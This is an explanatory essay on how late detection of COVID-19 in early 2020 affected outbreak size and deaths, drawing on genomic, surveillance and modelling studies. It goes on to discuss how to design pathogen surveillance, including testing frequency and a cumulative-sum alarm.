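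However, contact tracers found nobody he had infected. If he had started the outbreak, some of his virus's descendants should also have branched off before both extra mutations appeared, and some of those branches should have survived. Worobey and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 epidemics that began with him and sampling 294 genomes from each. In 95.5% of the epidemics, the sample included at least one virus a single mutation away from his, but the real sample from Washington included no such virus. No simulated epidemic produced a family tree like the real one.

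A larger set of about 1,000 real genomes complicated the result. It included one virus, from 29 March, that lacked both extra mutations, which gave the real tree two early branches. But 99% of the simulated epidemics had three or more, so Worobey and colleagues still judged the January traveller an unlikely source. They favoured a separate importation from China around 1 February (range 14 January to 15 February).

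The simulations assume that the sequenced viruses were a fair sample of those in circulation, which is doubtful for the first weeks. But the conclusion held when the model used slower growth or faster mutation, and the contact tracing also supports it. The later importation is therefore better supported, although the CDC wrote in its review that the true sequence of events will probably never be known.

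When the first local case in Washington was detected on 28 February, the virus had been spreading for 44 days if the January traveller was the source, or 27 days if it arrived on 1 February. An analyst who starts an exponential curve two weeks too early overstates the size of the outbreak 17-fold at a 3.4-day doubling time, or eightfold at the 4.7-day doubling time that Worobey and colleagues used in their simulations.

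The later date also changes the explanation of what went wrong, because it implies that officials had contained the one infection they knew about. In Bavaria, German officials apparently ended an outbreak among 16 employees of a car-parts supplier through testing and isolation. Contact tracing worked when officials knew where a chain of infection began, but it could not find chains that began with someone they had never tested.

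### What the Seattle Flu Study could see

The Seattle Flu Study could have found a local infection in someone with no known link to an outbreak, because its testing did not depend on travel history. It had been looking for influenza and other respiratory infections across the city since November 2018. According to *Early Detection of Covid-19 through a Citywide Pandemic Surveillance Platform*, it tested people who reported respiratory symptoms and agreed to take part, and it also used leftover samples from hospitals.

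The researchers did not begin testing for the new virus until late February. The Seattle Flu Study attributes its difficulties to conflicting state and federal regulations. Its laboratory did research, but under American law only a certified clinical laboratory may report results to patients. Worobey and colleagues also mention long delays before the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, approved testing of the study's stored samples.

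The first positive result came on 28 February, from a swab taken four days earlier. When the researchers went back through their stored samples, the earliest positive was from 21 February. All 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February were negative. If the study had tested every swab within a day or two, it would have found the virus around 22 or 23 February, five or six days sooner. At a doubling time of 3.4 days, the outbreak would then have been about a third of its size on 28 February.

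More than 5,000 negative samples are only weak evidence that the virus was absent until late February. Bedford and colleagues estimated that 1.1% of respiratory samples were positive on 1 March. If that share had been doubling every 3.4 days, it would have been about 0.14% on 20 February and much lower before that. At the study's average of about 100 samples a day, the expected number of positives in the whole period would be only about one. The study's counts over the next two weeks suggest slower growth, which would raise the expected number to about three, but finding none would still not be extraordinary.

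The rule for random sampling describes this case fairly well. Dividing the growth rate of 0.204 per day by about 100 samples a day gives an expected positive rate of 0.2% at first detection. The estimate for 21 February, again working back from 1 March, is 0.18%. With faster permission, the study would have detected the virus less than a week earlier. To find it around 10 February, the study would have needed about ten times as many swabs.

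### The four lines of evidence

*Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States*, a CDC review by Jorden, Rudman and colleagues (2020), combined four kinds of evidence about the weeks before 26 February. One came from a national system that receives emergency department records from about 4,000 health facilities. Jorden and colleagues looked for visits with fever and either a cough or breathing difficulty, or with a coronavirus diagnosis, in 14 counties where the virus spread early. They found no substantial increase in these visits before 28 February.

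Influenza masked the early spread of COVID-19 because the two illnesses have similar symptoms. Bedford and colleagues started from an estimate that 4.5% of people had a flu-like illness on 1 March, and calculated that about 0.05% of the population had COVID-19. For every person ill with COVID-19, roughly 90 had similar symptoms from something else. Two weeks earlier, at the same growth rate, COVID-19 would have accounted for about one flu-like illness in 1,600. An ordinary weekly change in influenza would have hidden an increase that small. Emergency departments may have treated some COVID-19 patients but could not have identified them from symptoms, so the detected share stayed near zero even among people who sought care.

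Stored respiratory samples gave the second line of evidence. Laboratories tested about 11,000 samples from several parts of the country, including Seattle, and found no positives from before 20 February. At five sites in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Texas and Wisconsin, all 2,620 samples taken up to 29 February were negative.

The fourth line of evidence came from individual cases that nobody recognised at the time. A woman in Santa Clara County, California, fell ill on 31 January and died on 6 February, and an unrelated man in the county died at home between 13 and 17 February. Neither had recently travelled abroad. The CDC later found the virus in tissue taken after their deaths. Symptoms usually start five days after infection, so the woman probably caught the virus around 26 January, a month before the first confirmed non-travel case. Someone infected with the Washington type of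 the virus had also probably boarded the *Grand Princess* cruise ship in San Francisco by 11 February.

Jorden and colleagues left out antibody surveys, which look for signs of past infection in blood, because false positives would have outnumbered the true ones. In their example, a survey is done in the Seattle area, which has 3.5 million residents, after the first 3,500 infections. Only 0.1% of residents would have antibodies, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people would produce ten false positives for every true one.

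Researchers concluded from this evidence that limited local spread had begun in late January or early February, after a single importation from China, and that several importations from Europe followed. The evidence was retrospective, and most of it came from places that happened to keep samples, so small outbreaks elsewhere could easily have gone undetected.

### Estimates for Europe and the United States

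Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, simulated the pandemic forward from Wuhan instead of tracing known viruses back. Their model divides the world into more than 3,200 populations around major transport hubs and links them by air travel and commuting. Each run starts with 20 infections in Wuhan between 15 November and 1 December 2019, and chance determines who infects whom and who travels. Davis and colleagues kept the runs that matched the cases other countries had detected in travellers from China by 21 January and in which Italy was the first European country with sustained local spread.

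The start of local spread is defined here as the first day with at least ten new local infections, since an outbreak of that size rarely dies out by chance. The median estimate was the week of 19 January for California and the week of 2 February for New York. Italy, the United Kingdom, Germany and France reached the threshold around the end of January. Most of these countries and states were still testing mainly people with symptoms who had been to China.

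The median for California may be too early. Davis and colleagues considered doubling times of about three to five days. If California had ten infections a day by 22 January, it would have had about 1,700 a day by 28 February at the slower rate and more than 50,000 at the faster one. Emergency departments in a state of nearly 40 million people might well have missed 1,700 infections a day, but they could hardly have missed 50,000. The estimates span several weeks, and the later dates fit the genomes and hospital data better.

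Davis and colleagues also compared their model's simulated infections with reported cases. They estimated that by 8 March surveillance had detected about 0.9% of infections in the United States and 3.5% in Europe. The uncertainty is large, with the American range running from 0.1% to 3.5%. By 14 March, the central estimates had risen to 1.7% and 7.7% as testing expanded. That increase would have nearly doubled reported American cases in six days even if the true total had not changed. If infections were doubling every three days, reported cases would have doubled about every two days.

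### How many weeks were missed?

The finding of "limited" early spread is consistent with the claim that the United States missed weeks of transmission, because an outbreak that grows exponentially can stay small for most of a long detection delay. If 0.05% of the Seattle area's 3.5 million people, or about 1,750, were ill with COVID-19 on 1 March, a 3.4-day doubling time implies that only about 80 were ill on 15 February and about 20 on 8 February.

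Officials could not realistically have avoided the whole four-week delay. Prompt testing of the Seattle Flu Study's existing samples would have revealed the virus five or six days earlier. A study ten times as large, with results in a day or two, might have found it around 12 February, about 16 days before it was discovered, when the outbreak was about one twenty-sixth of its size on 28 February. A doctor allowed to test any patient with unexplained pneumonia might have found it even sooner by luck, as the death on 6 February suggests, but officials could not have counted on that.

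Schuchat wrote that the American outbreak "appeared contained through February, and then accelerated rapidly". Large gatherings, crowded workplaces and newly imported cases did speed up its spread in March. But an epidemic that doubles at a constant rate also appears to accelerate suddenly when surveillance misses its early stages, and wider testing makes the apparent acceleration sharper.

Evidence of even earlier infections does not necessarily mean the delay was longer. *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* reports traces of the virus in samples from late January, at least six to eight weeks before the surge in New York City's hospitals. Most introductions die out, and without complete genomes the researchers could not tell whether those infections led to the later epidemic. Worobey and colleagues dated the introduction behind the city's largest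 cluster to about 12 February.

That was some eleven days after their date for Washington, yet Washington responded sooner. Researchers there sequenced the virus from the first local case on 29 February, saw that it resembled the January traveller's, and inferred that it had been spreading unseen for weeks. The traveller was probably not the source, but there was indeed an undetected outbreak. The researchers shared their result at once, and it played a decisive part in the state's early move to social distancing. Worobey and colleagues link that early move to Washington's greater success compared with New York.

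## What does a week of delay cost?

The best-known official estimate of the effect of delay comes from Britain. On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to avoid social contact and asked households to isolate if a member had symptoms. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July 2020 (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The executive summary of the inquiry's report puts the reduction in deaths at 48%.

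That is a large number of deaths, but well below what the formula e^(rd) predicts. If infections were doubling every three days, as Pellis and colleagues estimated for Europe, a week's delay would have multiplied them by five, and acting a week earlier would have prevented 80% of the deaths.

### The model behind the figure

The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by Knock, Whittles and colleagues at Imperial College London (2021). They modelled each English health-service region by dividing its population into people who could still catch the virus, people infected but not yet infectious, infectious people, and those who had recovered or died. Care homes and the stages of hospital treatment had their own compartments. The researchers adjusted the model until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions,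 bed occupancy, swab tests and antibody surveys up to December 2020. In the fitted model, each infected person at first infected 2.8 others on average.

Next they reran the model with the first lockdown on a different date. Moving it a week earlier cut estimated deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% range was 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, a reduction of between about a fifth and two-thirds. Moving the lockdown a week later raised the estimate to 132,800.

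Such a rerun assumes that people would have responded to the earlier measures as they did to the real ones, even though England did not record its first COVID-19 death until 5 March. The model also leaves out individual households and does not separately represent infections caught in hospital. The 95% range covers uncertainty within the model but not the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

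### The objection that modelling was presented as fact

The executive summary said that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. On the day the report appeared, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who have long criticised the official response, complained in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that it drew conclusions without adequately considering other explanations. They later attacked the 23,000 figure itself. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports their argument that a model of a "what if" cannot prove what would have happened.

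Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation agreed with them about the wording. In February 2026 it told the Inquiry, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that "established" overstated the confidence anyone could have in the 48% figure, though it did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. The Inquiry's secretary accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was "too definitive". He noted that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths, and that the finding about timing rests on all the evidence the Inquiry heard, not on one model.

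Heneghan and Jefferson also said that the model's assumptions are uncertain and untestable, which is largely true, since nobody can rerun March 2020. They said, correctly, that it mixes the effect of legal restrictions with that of voluntary changes in behaviour. Neil Ferguson, who gave the Imperial evidence, confirmed to the regulator that the model had both the advice of 16 March and the lockdown happening a week earlier. The 23,000 figure is therefore for advice on 9 March followed by a lockdown on 16 March, a bigger change than the one in the executive summary.

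Their remaining criticism, that the modelling was a scenario exercise and not a replicated, peer-reviewed study, was mostly wrong. The modelling was a retrospective analysis of nine months of data, and *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021. But two statisticians who rebuilt the model got a different answer.

### Were infections already falling?

Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number below one, the level at which an epidemic shrinks. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, tested this with their own version of the model. The Imperial version let the trend in contact rates change only at 12 dates, chosen to match government decisions. Wood and Wit let it change smoothly at any time and reset several rates to published values. In their version, infections were falling before 23 March.

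*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a method that needs no model of transmission. About half of those who died did so within 23 days of infection. The method uses the full spread of these delays to find the curve of past infections that best reproduces the daily deaths. For England, that curve peaks before the lockdown. In a large antibody survey of randomly chosen people, those who had been infected reported when their symptoms began, and their answers put the peak slightly earlier still.

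This is good evidence because death counts depend much less than case counts on who could get a test, and the survey did not use deaths at all. The exact days are less certain, since people misremember when they fell ill and the delay from infection to death varies by weeks.

If Wood and colleagues are right, the legal order did not stop the epidemic's growth, and bringing forward the order alone would have saved fewer than 23,000 people. But the week's delay could still have led to many deaths. If advice and people's own caution stopped the growth, the same caution a week earlier would have stopped it when the epidemic was much smaller. A government can issue advice a week earlier, but it can't be sure that people will already be as worried.

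### Other estimates

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, took a simpler approach, dividing England's confirmed cases into three periods and measuring the growth in each. Cases rose by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day once the advice had taken effect, then fell by 4% a day under lockdown. In their simulations, introducing all the measures a week earlier cut cases by 74% and prevented about 34,000 deaths. They cite two earlier British estimates, of 28,000 and 30,000 deaths prevented. The second is from *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (2020) by Greg Dropkin, an independent researcher, who put the initial growth rate at 0.254 per day, a doubling time of 2.7 days.

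Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman simulated the United States starting control measures on 8 March instead of 15 March. The Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* reports their final estimate of 32,335 fewer deaths by 3 May, or 49%. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 59,351 deaths, or 91%.

If acting a week earlier would have prevented a fraction c of the deaths, the delay multiplied deaths by 1/(1 − c). The last column of this table gives the doubling time that factor implies.

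| Study | Outcome | Prevented, 1 week earlier | Prevented, 2 weeks earlier | Doubling time implied by 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, England | Deaths | 48% | – | 7.4 days |
| Arnold and colleagues, England | Confirmed cases | 74% | 93% | 3.6 days |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman, United States | Deaths | 49% | 91% | 7.2 days |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman, New York area | Deaths | 78% | 97% | 3.2 days |

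The American average combines very different regional results. The New York area, where the outbreak was growing fast, accounts for more than half of the deaths that a week less delay would have prevented. In the rest of the country, deaths would have fallen by only about 35%.

Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the study's preprint, points out that the study treats all control measures as one package. The results therefore don't show which measures a government should bring forward. The Columbia researchers call their scenarios idealised, since real officials face uncertainty, economic worries and a public that may not yet see the danger.

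Studies of other countries give similar results. According to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, one German study found that moving social distancing by five days changed the total number of cases at least threefold. That implies a doubling time of about three days.

### Why the simple multiplier overstates the effect

The 80% figure assumes that infections kept doubling every three days throughout the week. But in March 2020 people were already responding to the news, and from 16 March they had official advice to stay apart.

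The effect of acting a week earlier depends on how fast cases were growing in the week it removes. At the growth rates Arnold and colleagues measured, moving all the measures a week earlier removes a week in which cases grew by 21% a day, and so reduces cases by 74%. Keeping the advice on 16 March and moving only the lockdown removes a week in which cases grew by 6% a day, which by the same arithmetic reduces cases by only about a third.

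Ferguson's clarification rules out the simplest version of this explanation for the Inquiry's 48%. The Imperial model moved the advice too, so the missing week should have been one of fast growth. Voluntary changes could still partly explain the figure if people had become careful before 16 March.

Care homes are probably another part. They accounted for about 28% of first-wave deaths, and Knock and colleagues found that infections among residents kept rising after the lockdown began, because staff cannot care for residents at a distance. In the extreme case where an earlier lockdown would have saved nobody in care homes, a 48% reduction in total deaths would require a two-thirds reduction among everyone else, which implies a doubling time of 4.4 days.

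The effect of a week's delay also varies in the Imperial model. Locking down a week late multiplied deaths by 2.7, while the week England actually lost multiplied them by 1.9. A week's delay may matter very little where growth has already stopped. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of the island of Ireland, found that moving the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect on hospital admissions, because people had already begun reducing their contacts.

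### Late detection and late decision

Better surveillance can shorten the time before officials know about an outbreak, but not the time they then take to decide what to do. Britain lost time in both ways. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* attributes part of the slow response to limited testing and weak surveillance, which left decision-makers unaware of how far the virus had spread. They did know it had arrived, because laboratories had confirmed the first British cases by the end of January.

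They could have found out sooner. British laboratories could process 1,500 tests a day by 11 March and more than 6,000 by 20 March, and a fraction of that capacity would have been enough for a useful survey. But Wood and colleagues note that nobody tested a random sample of the population until 25 April.

The Inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had thought, and that hospitals could be overwhelmed. The lockdown came ten days later, and an epidemic that doubles every three days grows tenfold in that time. More testing could have made the situation clear sooner, but it would not by itself have shortened the ten-day delay that followed.

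The two kinds of delay can overlap, because poor data lead to poor advice. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the Inquiry's finding that government scientists underestimated the speed of the spread and at first advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, says experts "advised us to do almost nothing". If the scientists had known the correct doubling time, they might have advised ministers differently.

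Events in the autumn of 2020 are more telling because governments had good surveillance by then, with a national survey regularly testing a large random sample of people. The Inquiry still concluded that the British, Welsh and Northern Irish governments again acted too late. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October.

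Waiting can be sensible if it lets officials choose a better response. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* cites research showing that it is sometimes better to hold a measure in reserve while learning more about a disease. But when an epidemic grows as fast as COVID-19 did in early 2020, there is effectively no time to learn more before officials must decide.

### When costs rise faster than infections

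A delay can also do more damage than e^(rd) predicts if it lets an outbreak outgrow whatever was containing it. Suppose, for example, that contact tracers can handle 200 new cases a day, and that an infected person infects 1.5 others on average, or 0.5 if the tracers reach them in time. At 400 cases a day the tracers reach half of them, so each case leads to one more on average and the outbreak holds steady. Below 400 the outbreak shrinks, but above 400 it grows, and its growth rate rises as the tracers reach a smaller share of cases.

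A health agency that starts tracing at 300 cases a day can therefore end this outbreak. If it waits a week, cases double to 600, tracing fails, and the agency needs a more drastic measure. Arnold and colleagues note that few countries in early 2020 had enough capacity to control their outbreaks by testing, tracing and isolation alone.

*The cost of delay before the next outbreak* (2026), a modelling study that uses Nigeria as its example, reports a threshold of this kind. Its model separates detected from undetected infections, includes delays in detection, reporting and response, and limits health system capacity. Beyond a critical delay, small further delays led to disproportionately larger peaks and rapid overload. Earlier detection and faster reporting improved containment even without much more healthcare capacity. The published abstract does not give the length of the critical delay,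 so a health ministry could not use it to set a target. The result also depends partly on the model's design, since a system with limited capacity will overload at some point.

Evidence from real epidemics is weaker. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared regions that issued the orders at different times. Regions that acted later generally took only modestly longer to reach the peak, but those that acted last took much longer, which would fit a threshold beyond which delay has a larger effect. The last regions to act may also have differed in other ways, and the time to the peak does not show how high it was.

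A delay that crowds hospitals can raise the share of infected people who die, as well as the number infected. Knock and colleagues estimated that this share fell from 1.00% at the start of England's first wave to 0.79% by its end. They attribute the fall to better treatment and reduced pressure on hospitals. Even if pressure explained all of it, each infection would have been only about a quarter more deadly at the start, a smaller effect than that of a week's growth. The effect could be much larger in a health system that ran out of oxygen or staff.

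### Could earlier measures have avoided the lockdown?

The Inquiry says that if the government had introduced restrictions before 16 March, the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all". The evidence that it would have been shorter is much stronger than the evidence that it would have been unnecessary.

Suppose that infections grow at a rate g before a lockdown and fall at a rate h during it, and that the government reopens once daily infections reach a set level. A delay of d days makes the starting level e^(gd) times higher, and bringing it back down takes an extra

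gd / h

days. With the rates that Arnold and colleagues measured, g is 0.19 and h is 0.041, so each day of delay adds about 4.7 days of lockdown and a week adds about 33. Their full simulation gives almost the same result: 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. The delay is so expensive because the epidemic grew much faster than the lockdown could shrink it.

A shorter first lockdown would not necessarily have meant fewer restrictions over the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. BBC News notes that the Inquiry does not claim that Britain's total pandemic death toll of 227,000 would have been lower.

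The lockdown could have been avoided only if milder measures had stopped the growth. In the Imperial model, which the Inquiry used for its 23,000 figure, they would not have. Arnold and colleagues also found that cases were still rising by 6% a day under the advice alone, doubling every 12 days. At that rate, earlier advice would have postponed the lockdown without removing the need for it. But testing was expanding rapidly in those weeks, which may have kept confirmed cases rising after infections had begun to fall.

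In contrast, the reconstruction by Wood and colleagues suggests that infections were already falling before 23 March, in which case milder measures were enough even on the dates they were introduced. Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home, also offers some support for this. Imperial researchers had predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths there under social distancing without a full lockdown, but fewer than 6,000 people died.

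The Inquiry can't easily accept that argument, because it also holds that the lockdown of 23 March was necessary. Its best argument that a lockdown was avoidable relies on the contact-tracing threshold. With far fewer infections, tracing might have provided the extra reduction that advice alone could not. That is plausible, but Britain would have needed much more testing capacity than it had in early March.

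### Which costs a delay multiplies

Costs that arise once per infection, such as hospital treatment, sick leave, laboratory tests and contact tracing, grow roughly in proportion to infections. If a week's delay doubles infections, these costs about double, until the hospitals or laboratories are full.

A day of lockdown, by contrast, costs about as much when 1,000 people are infected as when 100,000 are. Delay makes a lockdown more expensive mainly by making it longer, and by the formula above, each week of delay adds the same number of days, about 33. Developing a vaccine or running a national survey also costs about the same however many people are infected.

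Costs rise most sharply when an outbreak grows too large to control with measures that apply only to infected people and their contacts. Isolating a few hundred people costs little, but the next available measure may restrict tens of millions. Wood and colleagues put the cost of Britain's interventions at £1 trillion or more in extra borrowing and lost economic activity. They calculate that each year of life saved cost more than ten times what the health service normally pays to gain a year of life with a new drug. They acknowledge that some of the loss would have occurred anyway, because people avoid shops and restaurants during an epidemic.

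They offer these figures as an argument against lockdowns, but the figures also bear on timing. If a lockdown is going to happen anyway, starting it early is likely to save both money and lives. If the outbreak would have died out or slowed without one, an early lockdown incurs most of the cost for little benefit.

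## Where, how often and how cautiously should a surveillance system look?

A government can respond early to an outbreak only if it detects it early, which depends partly on the design of its surveillance system. The designers have to decide where to take samples, how often to test them and how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Adding sites and tests costs money, and requiring less evidence brings faster alarms but more false ones.

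### Hospitals, sewage and airports

Many proposals for detecting the next new pathogen involve testing hospital patients, sewage or air travellers. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares the three by simulation. In the hospital system, laboratories test emergency patients with severe signs of infection for whole families of viruses, such as coronaviruses, so they can find previously unknown members. Sewage monitoring uses similar tests every day at treatment plants, and air-travel monitoring tests international passengers who arrive with symptoms.

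Each simulated outbreak starts with one person, who infects a random number of others, and so on. The system notices each infection with probability p. The run ends once the system has noticed a set number of infections, k, and a further delay d has passed. The average size of the outbreak at detection is then k times the earlier result for a single noticed infection, or about

k × e^(rd) / p

To check the simulation, Liu and colleagues used it to predict how long each American state took to find its first COVID-19 case. The predictions were wrong by about a week on average.

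They then asked what each system would have done in Wuhan:

| System | Infections at detection | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| What happened (29 December 2019) | 3,413 | – |
| Hospital testing | 2,292 | 3 days earlier |
| Sewage testing | 4,575 | about 2 days later |
| Testing of air passengers | – | no earlier |

The three-day gain is small enough that it may not be real. The figure of 3,413 comes from simulated epidemics. Liu and colleagues kept only the quarter of them with the most infections and hospital admissions, because Wuhan's hospitals already had at least six COVID-19 patients by that date. Estimates by Jijón and colleagues imply only about 1,500 infections on 29 December. If those estimates are right, Wuhan's doctors noticed the virus sooner than the proposed hospital system would have. On either estimate, hospital testing would have changed the date of discovery by days rather than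 weeks.

Sewage testing did badly because Wuhan's treatment plants are so large. A hospital test finds one patient, however many healthy people live nearby, but sewage dilutes the virus, so a plant that serves twice as many people needs twice as many infections before a test turns positive. Liu and colleagues assumed that each Wuhan plant served 650,000 people. Sewage testing would have detected the outbreak before doctors did at any plant serving fewer than 480,000, and the average plant worldwide serves about 25,000. By the same scaling, an average plant would detect an outbreak at about 180 infections. But the outbreak would have to begin among the people it serves, and a city would need 26 such plants to cover as many people as one in Wuhan.

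### How the ranking changes with the disease

The best place to look depends on what the disease does to people. Ebola puts most of its victims in hospital, so p is high and hospital testing tends to work better. Polio makes few people seriously ill but passes into sewage. In the simulations, sewage testing caught a polio outbreak when it was 52% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The lag between infection and detection also matters. The amount of COVID-19 virus that an infected person sheds into sewage peaks about two days after infection, while a patient may take ten days to reach hospital. If infections double every three days, the outbreak grows more than sixfold in those eight days. Sewage monitoring is therefore more useful when infections grow fast and patients take a long time to reach hospital, provided that enough people shed the pathogen. Testing air passengers detected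 the outbreak first for only a few hypothetical diseases, because few people fly while they are ill.

Hospital testing would have caught HIV 110 weeks earlier, the longest gain in the study, and COVID-19 three days earlier, but the improvement in detection is the same for both. Liu and colleagues assumed that existing healthcare is two-thirds as likely as their hospital system to notice each infection, so an outbreak is always about a third smaller when hospital testing detects it. The time saved differs because HIV takes years to grow by that amount, while COVID-19 takes days.

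A positive sewage sample also gives doctors less information than a hospital case. It shows that a pathogen is present but not whether it makes people seriously ill, and it isn't linked to a particular patient. Officials may believe a report of an unfamiliar virus sooner if it comes from a hospital ward, where doctors can see the patients' symptoms.

*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) models a population resembling a deployed military force to compare detection methods that need no list of suspected pathogens. All of the strategies use metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample. One sequences samples from people with symptoms, another responds to signals from wearable sensors, and a third samples the environment continuously. Environmental sampling improved detection most,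 followed by the sensors. Both had less of an advantage over watching for symptoms when the disease spread easily, few infections were symptomless and people became infectious quickly, because such a disease soon becomes obvious anyway.

Surveillance of air travel also looks more promising if nobody has to pick out the sick passengers. Aircraft sewage can reveal an infection in anyone who used the toilet, whether or not they have symptoms. According to *Optimization and performance analytics of global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2024), 10 to 20 well-chosen sites around the world could provide early warning of respiratory diseases. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* describes a network of 20 airports: the three busiest international airports in each of the World Health Organization's six regions,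 plus two more in South America and Oceania. Choosing quieter airports generally delayed detection, because large hubs have more connections.

The practical evidence is so far more limited than the modelling, and nobody has yet shown that an airport network can find a new disease before doctors do. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* (2026) reports that a joint programme is feasible, based on six months of sampling aircraft sewage at one airport in each country. A review, *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* (2026), rates the evidence as strong for finding the COVID-19 virus in aviation sewage, moderate for tracking its variants and limited for other pathogens.

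### How often to test

Once an agency has chosen its sites, it has to decide how often to test. *Optimal environmental testing frequency for outbreak surveillance* (Olejarz, Oliveira Roster and colleagues) starts with a toy example in which a pathogen doubles at every time step and a test costs as much as one infection. Tests begin well before the pathogen arrives. If the agency tests every two steps, it runs 13 tests and finds the outbreak at size 2, for a total cost of 15. Testing every four steps takes only 7 tests, but the outbreak reaches size 8 before it is found, so the total is again 15. Testing every three steps takes 9 tests and finds the outbreak at size 4, for a total of 13, the lowest of the three.

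Their full model allows for chance. Suppose that

- each test costs c₁, and the agency tests every Δ days
- new outbreaks begin at random, λ per day on average
- each infection costs c₂
- a test picks up any one infection with probability p

Testing costs c₁/Δ per day. If the average outbreak has n infections when a test finds it, disease costs λc₂n per day. Olejarz and colleagues derive an approximation for n, which gives a total daily cost of

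C = c₁/Δ + λc₂ × [(e^(rΔ) − 1) / (rΔ)] × [1 − (1 − e^(−rΔ)) / ln(1 − p)]

The first square bracket is the average size of an outbreak at the first test after it begins, which would be its size at discovery if tests never missed it. The second bracket accounts for further growth while tests miss the outbreak. It is always greater than one because ln(1 − p) is negative, and it is large when p is small.

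The best interval follows from a simpler form. When p is small and the outbreak does not grow much between tests, n is close to 1 + rΔ/p. As Δ increases, the testing cost c₁/Δ falls and the disease cost λc₂rΔ/p rises, and their sum is lowest when the two are equal. Solving for the number of tests per day, 1/Δ, gives

best frequency ≈ √(λ × c₂ × r / (c₁ × p))

For a range of possible pathogens, Olejarz and colleagues sum the quantity under the square root, weighting each kind of pathogen by how often it emerges.

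For a worked case, take the values that they use to illustrate the model and read the time unit as a day. An outbreak begins every 100 days on average (λ = 0.01) and grows at 0.1 per day, a doubling time of about seven days. A test has a 1% chance of picking up any one infection, and it costs as much as an infection. The best frequency is then √0.1, or 0.32 tests a day, which is a test about every three days. The full equation gives these costs:

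| Days between tests | Average outbreak at discovery | Testing cost per day | Disease cost per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 31 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 608 | 0.03 | 6.08 | 6.11 |

The total cost hardly changes between testing every two days and testing every five, which helps because nobody knows the inputs well. The best testing frequency also varies only with the square root of the cost of an infection. An agency that underestimates that cost by a factor of four will test half as often as it should, which in this example raises the total cost by about a quarter.

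When errors are large, however, testing too rarely is much worse than testing too often. Testing ten times too often multiplies the total by about five, nearly all of it spent on tests. Testing ten times too rarely multiplies it by almost eleven, and beyond that the penalty grows exponentially with the interval. Olejarz and colleagues found the same imbalance when they let the growth rate vary, because an unusually fast pathogen can do enormous damage between widely spaced tests. An agency that is unsure of the growth rate should therefore test more often than its best guess implies.

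The formula also implies that a less sensitive test should be run more often, because the agency needs more attempts to find the same outbreak. An agency that chooses a cheaper, less sensitive test may therefore have to spend some of the savings on extra rounds of testing.

The model assumes that the agency stops an outbreak as soon as it finds one. Olejarz and colleagues suggest allowing for a slower response by multiplying the cost of each infection by a constant. If the response takes d days, that constant is e^(rd), and the best testing frequency is multiplied by its square root. A slow response therefore makes surveillance less useful and also more expensive, because the agency should test more often. In the worked case, an outbreak doubles during a seven-day response, so the agency should test about 1.4 times as often.

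### How the cumulative-sum detector works

So far we have treated a positive test as conclusive. Often, though, the only evidence is a rise in a count, which can happen by chance. The theory of quickest change detection covers how to raise an alarm soon after a real change without raising too many false ones. Its standard tool is the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe in their survey of the field, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

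Suppose a laboratory normally finds an average of 20 positive samples a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and wants to know quickly if the average has risen to 25. The detector divides the probability of each day's count at the higher average by its probability at the normal one, and takes the logarithm of that ratio as the day's score. If the counts follow a bell curve, the score is (count − 22.5)/5, which averages −0.5 a day before the rise and +0.5 after it.

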